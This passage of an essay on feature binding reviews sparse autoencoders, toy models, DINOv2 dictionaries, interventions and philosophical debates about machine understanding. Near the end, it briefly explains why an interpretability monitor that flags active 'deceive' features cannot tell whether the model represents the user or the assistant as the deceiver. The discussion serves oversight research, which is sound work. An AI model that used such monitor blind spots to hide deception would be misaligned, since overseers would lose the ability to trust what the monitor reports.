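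The first term measures the error in reconstructing the activation. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages active entries, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Each direction must have length one. Otherwise, training could double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ strongest entries.

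### One entry is cheaper than two

Suppose a network codes an object's colour and shape separately, with red as the vector (1, 0) and square as (0, 1). A red square is then (1, 1). A dictionary with separate entries for red and square reconstructs it by activating both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. A single "red square" entry of length one points along $(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$, so it needs strength $\sqrt2$ to give (1, 1), for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the "red square" entry even though the network has no unit for red squares. Keeping only the strongest entries has the same effect, because the combined entry replaces two active entries with one.

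A sparse autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning combinations of features instead of the separate features. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas described this incentive in 2024, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Which features the autoencoder learns depends on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. Listing the attributes separately takes six entries, while covering every combination takes nine. An autoencoder with only six entries would reconstruct some objects badly if it used them for combinations, so it has to learn the separate features unless the penalty is very heavy. With nine entries, it can learn the combinations and reduce the penalty. Two researchers using dictionaries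 of different sizes could therefore find "red" and "red square", respectively, in the same activations.

A "red square" entry is therefore not evidence that the network has a conjunctive code. Separate entries for red and square are not good evidence against one either, because a weak interaction may end up in the reconstruction error.

The list of active entries also doesn't reliably show which features belong together when one vector represents two objects. If a network adds up separable codes, a red square with a blue circle and a red circle with a blue square both give (1, 1, 1, 1). With separate entries, the autoencoder lists red, blue, square and circle at the same strength for both scenes. With entries for combinations, it could reconstruct the vector as a red square plus a blue circle or as a red circle plus a blue square, with a penalty of about 2.83 either way. The encoder receives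 the same vector for both scenes, so it produces the same list, which is wrong for at least one of them. An entry that reliably detects red squares when objects appear alone could therefore be active in a picture without a red square.

### Toy models with known features

Researchers seldom know the true features of a real network, so Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) made tiny networks whose inputs had known features, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models*. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, comparable to two colours and two shapes. The network compressed each input into two numbers, placing the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other.

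In the first experiment, colour and shape always had the same strength. Of five autoencoders trained on the two numbers with the same settings, only one found any of the original features. The others learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of colour and shape. But commenters objected that all the activations lay on the diagonals, so the autoencoders had described their data correctly and could not have found the original axes from it. The lead author, Evan Anders, agreed.

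In a second experiment, the two strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, so the activations filled the whole square. The autoencoders learned the combinations even more consistently, and the penalty explains why. If an input has strengths $a$ and $b$, separate entries cost $a+b$, which is 1 on average. Two neighbouring diagonal entries can reconstruct the same input perfectly at a cost of

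$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}+\frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\max(a,b),$$

which averages 0.94. The saving is small, but it favours the combinations.

Diagonal entries lose their advantage when features often occur alone. An input with only one feature, at strength $a$, has a penalty of $a$ with separate entries and $\sqrt2\,a$ with diagonal ones. For a dictionary of four entries, separate entries have the lower average penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. When Anders and colleagues used 75%, more autoencoders found the original features, but many still did not, and success did not clearly depend on the training settings. If the network arranged its features as before, the penalty can't explain these failures. Some autoencoders probably got stuck in a poor solution.

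Natural images fall in between. A patch of clear sky has a colour but no distinct shape, whereas a visible shape nearly always has some colour. The incentive to combine features may therefore depend on the features and on the autoencoder's training images.

### Are there canonical units?

Many researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the true features of a network. Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested whether autoencoders find such a set in the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 Small.

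One test of completeness was to move entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. Adding such entries to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. Other entries in the larger dictionary resembled several entries in the smaller one, as a "blue square" entry would resemble both "blue" and "square".

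One way to test whether a dictionary's entries are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on their directions. When this was done for a dictionary of 49,152 entries, the second autoencoder rewrote each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German and a few others. A language model asked to match such breakdowns to one of five descriptions chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

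This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain composite entries. But the more basic directions explained only 55% of the variance, and the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other people who fit the list. The experiment also analyses the dictionary rather than how GPT-2 uses the directions, so it doesn't show whether the model treats Einstein as a unit.

Splitting and combining can also leave gaps. A general entry may stop responding whenever a more specific one takes over, so that "red" is active for every red thing except red triangles. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for similar gaps in language models, using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. If the active entries formed a bag of features, "yellow shovel" should activate everything that "shovel" does, plus the entries for yellow. Wide autoencoders behaved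 this way on toy data, but in real models, adding adjectives often removed entries that had been active for the noun. When this happens, the list of active entries doesn't reliably show what is present. Losing entries is not evidence of binding, though, because the entries that remain may still not show which adjective goes with which noun.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer the strongest reply to Leask and colleagues. They assume that every activation is exactly the sum of at most $K$ feature directions, that the directions are distinct enough, and that the inputs cover every set of $K$ features with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no comparable dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries overall must sometimes activate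 at least twice as many. Their informal example is a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so separate words for tree and sidewalk are more efficient.

The theorem doesn't cover the case of three colours and three shapes, because single objects violate its assumptions. No object is both wholly red and wholly blue, so the inputs don't include every pair of features, and in this simple example the strengths of colour and shape don't vary either. The separate dictionary has six entries and activates two per object, while the dictionary of combinations activates one and can still be exact.

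Peng and colleagues also predict that larger dictionaries will keep many of the entries found in smaller ones. They tested this on two models that turn text into vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries, about 70% had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their entries. By contrast, the directions found by a standard method for identifying the main directions of variation usually had no overlap, and never more than 15%. General features that disappeared as a dictionary grew sometimes returned in still larger ones, alongside specific features.

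These results make it hard to dismiss dictionary entries as arbitrary. They don't settle whether the entries are the network's own units, because autoencoders trained to keep few entries active might all learn the same combinations of those units. The experiments used text, so we don't know whether entries for colours and shapes in a vision network would be equally stable.

### A dictionary for DINOv2

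For *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the tokens DINOv2-B produced from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. Each token is a list of 768 numbers, and only about eight entries were active per token. Ordinary autoencoders tend to learn different entries each time they are trained, so the researchers made the results more consistent by requiring every entry to be a weighted average of real activations. The dictionary explained just over 88% of the variance.

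The remaining 12% or so could matter for binding, because a similarly small share of the variance in CLIP's whole-image vectors carries useful information about whole objects. A dictionary could reconstruct DINOv2's tokens this well and still leave out most of an equally small interaction.

Fel and colleagues examined which entries mattered most when they used the tokens for particular tasks. For labelling the regions of an image, the top 50 entries all responded along the outlines of objects. For estimating depth, the important entries fell into three families, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture.

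For the task of naming the object in a photograph, the top three entries for several categories included a kind that the researchers call "Elsewhere". One such entry was active all over a picture of a rabbit except on the rabbit. It stopped being active when the researchers covered the rabbit, so it was not simply detecting the background. A map of where the entry is active would therefore suggest that the network relies on the grass, when the response depends on an animal elsewhere in the picture. This also makes it harder to infer binding from location, because two entries that are active on the same patch may describe different things.

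The geometry of the dictionary did not fit the linear representation hypothesis very well. Features packed as efficiently as possible should overlap as little as possible, but groups of entries were more alike than random directions would be. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts. Three entries were active across the whole data set and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Entries that often occurred together were only slightly more similar than others (correlation 0.28).

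Fel and colleagues propose an alternative, the *Minkowski representation hypothesis*. In this account, the network has groups of landmark points, called archetypes, for such things as animals, colours and textures. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, and the token is the sum of these contributions:

$$x=\sum_{g}\sum_{j} z_{gj}\,a_{gj},\qquad z_{gj}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j z_{gj}=1,$$

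where $a_{gj}$ is archetype $j$ of group $g$. A patch might lie close to "rabbit" among the animals and close to "brown" among the colours. A concept is then a point or region rather than a direction that one can follow indefinitely. The proposal fits the design of transformers, since each attention head computes a weighted average and the layer adds up the results from all its heads.

Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and acknowledge that other arrangements could produce the same patterns. They found that as few as ten archetypes per image could reconstruct the image's tokens about as well as the autoencoder did. But the comparison favours the archetypes, because each image gets its own ten, while the autoencoder uses the same 32,000 dictionary entries for every image.

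Even if the hypothesis is true, the units are no easier to identify. One can generally divide the same space of activations into groups of archetypes in more than one way, so a single layer's activations cannot determine the right division. Attention weights and earlier layers may provide additional evidence. The new geometry also doesn't solve the binding problem for pooled vectors, because the groups' contributions are still added together.

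### Useful without being unique

Many researchers who use sparse autoencoders accept that the dictionary is one of several possible descriptions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the entries as estimates of a model's features that need further evaluation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, rejects the idea that an autoencoder reveals a unique feature basis. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task.

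A dictionary of features can be useful even if it isn't the only possible one. *IRIS* (2026) compares how many units in different vision transformers respond selectively to the orientation of lines. Individual activations mix orientation with other attributes, so the researchers trained a dictionary for each layer they studied, always with 2,048 entries and the same penalty. This makes the networks comparable even if another dictionary would divide the features differently. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends training such dictionaries to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers can then check these discoveries with other methods, so it matters little whether the dictionary is unique.

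This defence is convincing for exploration and for comparisons. It doesn't help determine whether a network codes colour and shape jointly, because that question is about the units themselves, and the size of the dictionary can change the answer. *MetaSAEs* (2026) seeks more basic entries by penalising those that a small second dictionary can rebuild from a few parts. This should favour "red" and "square" over "red square", but the preference would again come partly from the training objective. Finding out how the network codes the combination still requires measuring the interaction in the original activations.

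### Changing the activations

Probes, similarity measures and dictionaries describe activations but do not show that the network uses what they find. A causal intervention tests this by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. It assumes that the change affects only the intended information and leaves the network in a state it could reach by itself.

A drop in accuracy, like the one after Li and colleagues' shuffling, is the weakest kind of positive result, because almost any damage can cause one. A specific, predicted error is much stronger evidence, because random damage would rarely make a model name the other object's colour as consistently as it did when Assouel and colleagues swapped position indices.

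An ideal test for binding would show a network a red square and a blue circle, then swap only the network's information about which colour goes with which shape. The network should then report a blue square and a red circle. If it no longer reports red at all, the change has damaged the features too. Random changes of the same size should not make the reported colours swap. The output must also depend on the pairing, so a network that only names the main object in a photograph can't provide this evidence.

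Large changes to a network's activations can be misleading. Fel and colleagues found that a straight line between two of DINOv2's tokens soon leaves the region where real tokens lie. Adding a large multiple of a "red" direction might therefore produce an activation that no image would, and the network's response may tell us little about how it normally processes images. Inserting activations recorded from another real image reduces this risk, although they may still form an unusual combination with the rest of the picture.

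A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the network may store the same information in several tokens or pass it through several attention heads. If researchers change one copy, later layers can still use the others. A successful intervention shows that the network uses the information, but the result applies only to the task, layer and images in the experiment.

The same restriction applies to the claims in the table.

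| Claim | Least evidence that would support it | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| "It codes colour separately" | Across all combinations of colour and shape, the interaction is no larger than noise, in a test that could have detected a meaningful one | An accurate colour probe; perpendicular average directions; a "red" dictionary entry |
| "It binds colour to shape" | A simple probe distinguishes new scenes that have the same features in the same numbers but swapped pairings, and does clearly better than on pixels or an untrained network | Success with single objects; a "red square" dictionary entry |
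| "It uses the binding" | Exchanging the pairing while preserving the features makes the network's own output swap them too, and random changes of equal size do not | A successful probe; a general drop in accuracy |

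## What the answer implies for machine understanding

People mean different things when they ask whether a machine understands a picture. Some want to know whether it reliably gives the right answers. Others want to know whether it has a structured model of the scene that represents each object, its attributes and its relations to other objects. Still others want to know whether it consciously grasps what it sees, as people do when they notice that a square is red.

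Reliable answers do not require a structured model. Suppose there are only 2,016 possible pictures, each showing a different pair of objects, and that each object has one of eight colours and one of eight shapes. A program could store every picture with the answers to 64 questions about it, such as "Is there a red square?" It would always answer correctly by looking up one of its 129,024 stored answers, although nothing in it stood for red. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, notes that philosophers have long assumed that such lookup tables have no mind, even if they behave intelligently.

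Lookup tables become impractical as scenes vary more. No network could have stored every possible version of the eighteen-object pictures that Huang and colleagues used, so if a network answers correctly about enough new combinations, that is good evidence that it has some internal structure.

A structured model also involves more than pairing colours with shapes. In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) argue that reducing a million signals from the retina to a few relevant objects requires knowledge of the physical world, earlier glimpses of the same scene and a sense of what matters for the current goal. Grabbing and pulling things may help infants learn to see objects, and adults can still pull on something to check whether it is a single object. To think of something as an object is therefore partly to expect certain results from pulling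 it. Binding is a small part of such a model, but the model needs it because predicting what happens when someone pulls the red block requires knowing which block is red.

### Recombining the parts of a scene

In 1988, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property of thought *systematicity*. Applied to scenes, their argument runs as follows:

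- Anything that understands a scene with a red square and a blue circle can also understand one with a blue square and a red circle.
- Unless this is a coincidence, it must represent both scenes with the same parts and also represent how the parts go together.
- Representing which colour goes with which shape is binding.
- Therefore, anything that understands such scenes binds.

Fodor and Pylyshyn directed their argument at the neural networks of the time. They thought a network whose units only excite or inhibit one another could learn to represent one of two related thoughts without the other. They also thought a network with the right structure would just be another way of running a symbol system, much as different computers can run the same program.

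*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Klaus Greff, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber, uses similar reasoning to explain why networks generalise less well than people. They argue that networks cannot flexibly bind information that is spread across many units. To do so, a network would need to separate its input into entities, keep the information about each entity apart, and combine the entities into new inferences and predictions. Research since 2020 suggests uneven progress on these three tasks. Vision transformers group patches into objects fairly well and keep much of the information about each object apart in their patch tokens, but they are less reliable with new combinations.

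Human perception is not perfectly systematic either. In the Thatcher effect, people easily notice that the eyes and mouth of an upright face have been flipped, but often miss the change when the whole face is upside down. We still say that people understand faces, so it seems too strict to require a system to handle every rearrangement of a scene, and more sensible to ask how many it handles and which ones.

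The claim that systematicity requires separate parts led to a long dispute. Smolensky's tensor products partly answered that claim. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not really present in the vector and so cannot cause anything.

Recent experiments make this objection less convincing. Assouel and colleagues exchanged position indices in a vision-language model and found that these indices determined which object's colour the model named. Each index was just one component of a longer vector and had no separate symbol. This shows that information can affect a network's behaviour without having a unit or token of its own, though it does not show that the model uses tensor products.

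Fodor and Pylyshyn make a stronger point when they ask why the ability to think one thing should *always* come with the ability to think its rearrangement. Nothing guarantees this in a neural network. Even the small transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained could handle unfamiliar objects only after training on a large share of the possible ones. Researchers therefore have to test each network on each kind of combination. This undermines any blanket claim that neural networks understand scenes or that they can't.

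Binding is also not enough for understanding. A graphics program draws a scene from a file that pairs each object with its colour, shape and position. A programmer can recombine these entries, but few people would say that the file understands the scene. Adding software that predicted how the objects would fall or collide would bring the system closer to the kind of model that Peters and Kriegeskorte describe. Someone who still refused to call this understanding would have to require something more, such as consciousness or much broader knowledge.

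### Do swapped attributes show a lack of understanding?

Vision-language models sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. A more direct argument is that these models do not understand the picture, because something that did would not make this mistake.

By the same reasoning, people would not understand what they see, because they have illusory conjunctions too. People often make these errors only when they are rushed, and can correct them by looking again, but the moving dots that Arnold describes mislead people even when they look steadily. Still, that effect requires a carefully designed display, whereas the models in the 2024 experiments made mistakes with plain coloured shapes.

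Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors of both people and models to interference, which arises whenever a system uses the same resources to represent several things at once. Handling things one at a time avoids this interference. If they are right, the models lack a way to work through a scene but may still represent its structure.

The pattern of errors can help distinguish these possibilities. A pure bag of features doesn't record which of two objects is red, so it should do no better than chance even with just those two. A system that binds features but suffers from interference should do well with a few objects and worse as their number grows. With two objects, CLIP does little better than chance at choosing between correct and swapped captions, which fits the first pattern. The models that Campbell and colleagues tested fit the second. Both kinds of model make binding errors, but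 only the first pattern suggests that the pairing of features with objects has almost no effect on the answer.

Probes can read the pairing from CLIP's image vectors and from its text vectors separately, so even CLIP's failure does not show that the information is missing. Something similar may happen in people if, as Quilty-Dunn's symposium talk proposed, verbal report relies on a different kind of binding from the ones vision uses internally. A person or model that gives a wrong answer in words may therefore still represent the information but fail to access it.

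How much this defence helps a model depends on what we mean by understanding. Information that a probe can find should count if the question is whether the model has a structured representation, provided that the probe did not do the binding itself, but it should not count for someone who relies on the model's answers. If a repair assistant points to the wrong cable when asked for the damaged red one among twelve others, it doesn't help the user that a probe could have found the right one.

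Arguments based on models' errors also go out of date quickly. Hoel notes that surprising findings about how language models work often fail to replicate in newer models. The test for this weakness still applies to newer models. To show that a model has it, one has to find that the model confuses objects that share features more often than it confuses the same number of objects that don't.

### Relying on what usually goes together

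One can extend Scholte and de Haan's argument about the brain to machines. A system that has learned which features usually go together can infer the pairing without representing it in each scene. It can therefore understand ordinary scenes without binding.

How well this works depends on how strong the regularities are. Suppose a picture shows a tomato and a leaf, one red and the other green. If both pairings were equally common, a list of these features would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about which is which. If the tomato is the red one in 99% of such pictures, the list leaves only about 0.08 bits:

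$$-0.99\log_2 0.99-0.01\log_2 0.01\approx 0.08.$$

A system that always assumes tomatoes are red is right 99% of the time, but it is wrong about every picture of a green tomato beside a red leaf. It relies on general knowledge about tomatoes and ignores which object in the picture has which colour. People often ask about a scene because something in it is unusual, so the rare cases may matter more than their frequency suggests.

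The argument is also weak for many ordinary scenes. Paint, cars and clothes come in many colours. If one person in a photograph wears a red coat and another a blue one, a machine can't work out who wears which from general facts about people and coats. Nor can it work out from such facts who is handing a parcel to whom. Regularities help most with fruit and leaves, and least with the manufactured things and social situations that people often ask machines about.

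Scholte and de Haan accept that the brain needs additional processing for harder cases, such as partly hidden objects. They also think that the way artificial networks avoid the binding problem has a drawback. A network's representations depend so directly on the current input that it cannot maintain a stable representation of an object when something hides it, the viewpoint changes or the input stops briefly, whereas people can keep such a representation and update it. Scholte and de Haan leave open how networks avoid needing a separate code for every combination and still generalise to new situations. Their case is therefore fairly strong for the rapid recognition of familiar objects, but much weaker for a model of the scene that allows someone to reason about what is behind the box.

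### Grades of understanding

Some researchers think whether a machine understands should not be a yes-or-no question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that one can look for these connections inside a model. They distinguish grades of understanding by what the model's internal mechanisms connect.

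*Conceptual* understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A model might have a direction in its activations that responds to a particular bridge whether the text uses its English name, its French name or a description. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects such features through facts that happen to be true, and tracks changes in them. A model that follows a board game might update an internal record of which squares are occupied after every move. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a mechanism that produces them.

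Clock arithmetic provides a clear example of such a mechanism. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One could memorise this and every similar sum, or turn both numbers into angles. Nine hours is 270 degrees and five hours is 150, which add up to 420 degrees, or one full turn and 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on sums of this kind, on a clock with 113 hours, had learned a version of this method. It represented numbers by sines and cosines and combined them using formulas such as

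$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b.$$

During training, the network first memorised the sums it had seen, and only later became accurate on new ones.

Binding matters differently to each of these grades. A model could have concepts of red and square and still be a bag of features. Recording a particular scene requires more, because "the square is red" connects a colour with one object among several. Learning that tomatoes are usually red connects two concepts, but does not record the colour of the tomato in the picture. The position indices in vision-language models, which connect an object named in a caption with the features at its location, are a better example of the mechanism required. A rule that computes the code for a blue triangle from the codes for blue and triangle would be a candidate for principled understanding. Uselis and colleagues found evidence of such a rule in their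 small transformers, but not in CLIP.

This approach makes disagreements testable. Researchers can look for a mechanism and change it to see what happens, instead of arguing about whether a model "really" understands red squares.

But the grades make more sense as different kinds of understanding than as a ranking, and a system can have any one kind on one subject and lack it on another. The network that adds numbers on a clock has a general method, yet it has no concept of time and can't do anything else. It seems odd to rank it above a model that has thousands of concepts and a few memorised facts about each.

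Models may also use several mechanisms for the same task. Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that mechanisms work in parallel in language models, and that this makes the models' thinking quite unlike ours. For example, a model might use an object's position to find its colour in simple pictures but fall back on a general association in crowded ones. Its grade of understanding would then depend on the question and the picture. Finding one sophisticated mechanism shows that the model can use it, but researchers would still need to find out how often it does.

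Others would object that none of these mechanisms amounts to understanding. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any Chinese. He argued that running a program could not be enough for understanding. Better mechanisms would not satisfy him, because the person could carry out those too. People who think understanding comes in degrees can reply that they are describing abilities, and that the word "understanding" often refers to abilities, but this reply does not address conscious understanding.

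### Unity of experience

A person who sees a red square beside a blue circle experiences both as parts of one scene. Explaining why this happens is the *phenomenal* binding problem. Revonsuo (1999), in *Binding and the Phenomenal Unity of Consciousness*, points out that people use the term "binding problem" for several questions, only some of which concern consciousness.

*Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* (Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, 2025) distinguishes phenomenal binding from functional binding. Functional binding succeeds if a system connects pieces of information correctly and acts appropriately. The system can do this in sequence, using the colour and shape of one object and then those of the next. Phenomenal binding requires the contents to be present together in one experience. Even those who think consciousness is often fragmented still need to explain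 phenomenal binding, because anyone who has ever experienced two words at the same time has had such an experience.

Percy and Gómez-Emilsson give two reasons why functional binding in general cannot be the same as phenomenal binding. First, one can correctly describe a brain as processing information at the level of molecules, neurons or whole regions, but a person's experience at a given moment does not seem to exist separately at each level. Second, the brain processes much information without the person being aware of it. These are good reasons to reject the idea that *all* connected information comes with a unified experience. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson acknowledge that some particular kind of processing still might.

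Percy and Gómez-Emilsson examine the answer offered by *integrated information theory*, which identifies a conscious being with a set of units that is more integrated than any competing set. The theory treats this set as a single entity, so it does not have to explain how separate experiences in its parts join up. But the most integrated set in a brain can change from moment to moment. If a set elsewhere in the brain becomes more integrated than the current one, either the self jumps to a new place or a second self appears beside the first. Percy and Gómez-Emilsson think the theory's supporters need to choose between these consequences or explain why the choice does not arise.

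Hoel cites *The phenomenal binding problem for neural networks* (Percy and Agarwal, 2026, *Consciousness and Cognition*) for the claim that a network's ability to combine information does not explain phenomenal binding. He wants engineers to build AI systems that are as unlikely as possible to be conscious, and one way he suggests is to prevent this kind of binding. One of his proposals is to show that no *feedforward* network, in which information flows from input to output without loops, could meet even the minimum conditions for a unified experience.

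A vision transformer processing a single image is feedforward in this sense, so such a result would apply to it directly. But one can often rewrite a network with loops as a larger feedforward network that produces the same outputs over a limited number of steps. If only the version with loops could have a unified experience, no test of their outputs would reveal the difference. Hoel's proposal therefore depends on an argument about what consciousness requires, which experiments on colours and shapes cannot provide.

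The amount of binding information that probes recover from a network has no clear bearing on whether the network experiences anything. A failure to bind would not prove that the network lacks experience either, since patients with Balint's syndrome have trouble binding features and nobody thinks they are unconscious.

### What a list of features leaves open

Functional binding matters to anyone who wants to read a model's internal states, whether or not the model is conscious. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* points out that binding problems arise in language as well as in vision, because a sentence combines words in a particular structure. Suppose a sparse autoencoder shows that entries for "dog", "bite" and "man" are active. The list of entries is the same whether the model read that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog.

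Entries for roles, such as "dog as attacker" and "man as victim", would solve the problem for this sentence but not for a longer passage. Suppose one vector represents a passage in which the dog bit the man and the cat scratched the child. The active entries are then "dog as attacker", "cat as attacker", "man as victim", "child as victim", "bite" and "scratch". Either animal could have done the biting and either person could have been bitten, so there are four possible readings. Three such events would allow $(3!)^2=36$ readings.

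This matters for monitoring AI systems. If entries for "user", "assistant" and "deceive" are active, the model may represent the user as deceiving the assistant, or the assistant as deceiving the user. The same entries might also be active because the model is summarising a novel or processing a statement that nobody deceived anyone. An alarm triggered by "deceive" could still help people choose which conversations to examine, but it would not show what the model represents as true.

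Huang and colleagues observe that research on neural networks has focused on whether one can decode and reuse individual features, and has neglected how they are linked. To read a sentence or a scene from a model's activations, researchers need to find those links too. As with colours and shapes, they could swap whatever in the activations distinguishes the dog's role from the man's, then check whether the model's answer about who needs a bandage changes from the man to the dog.
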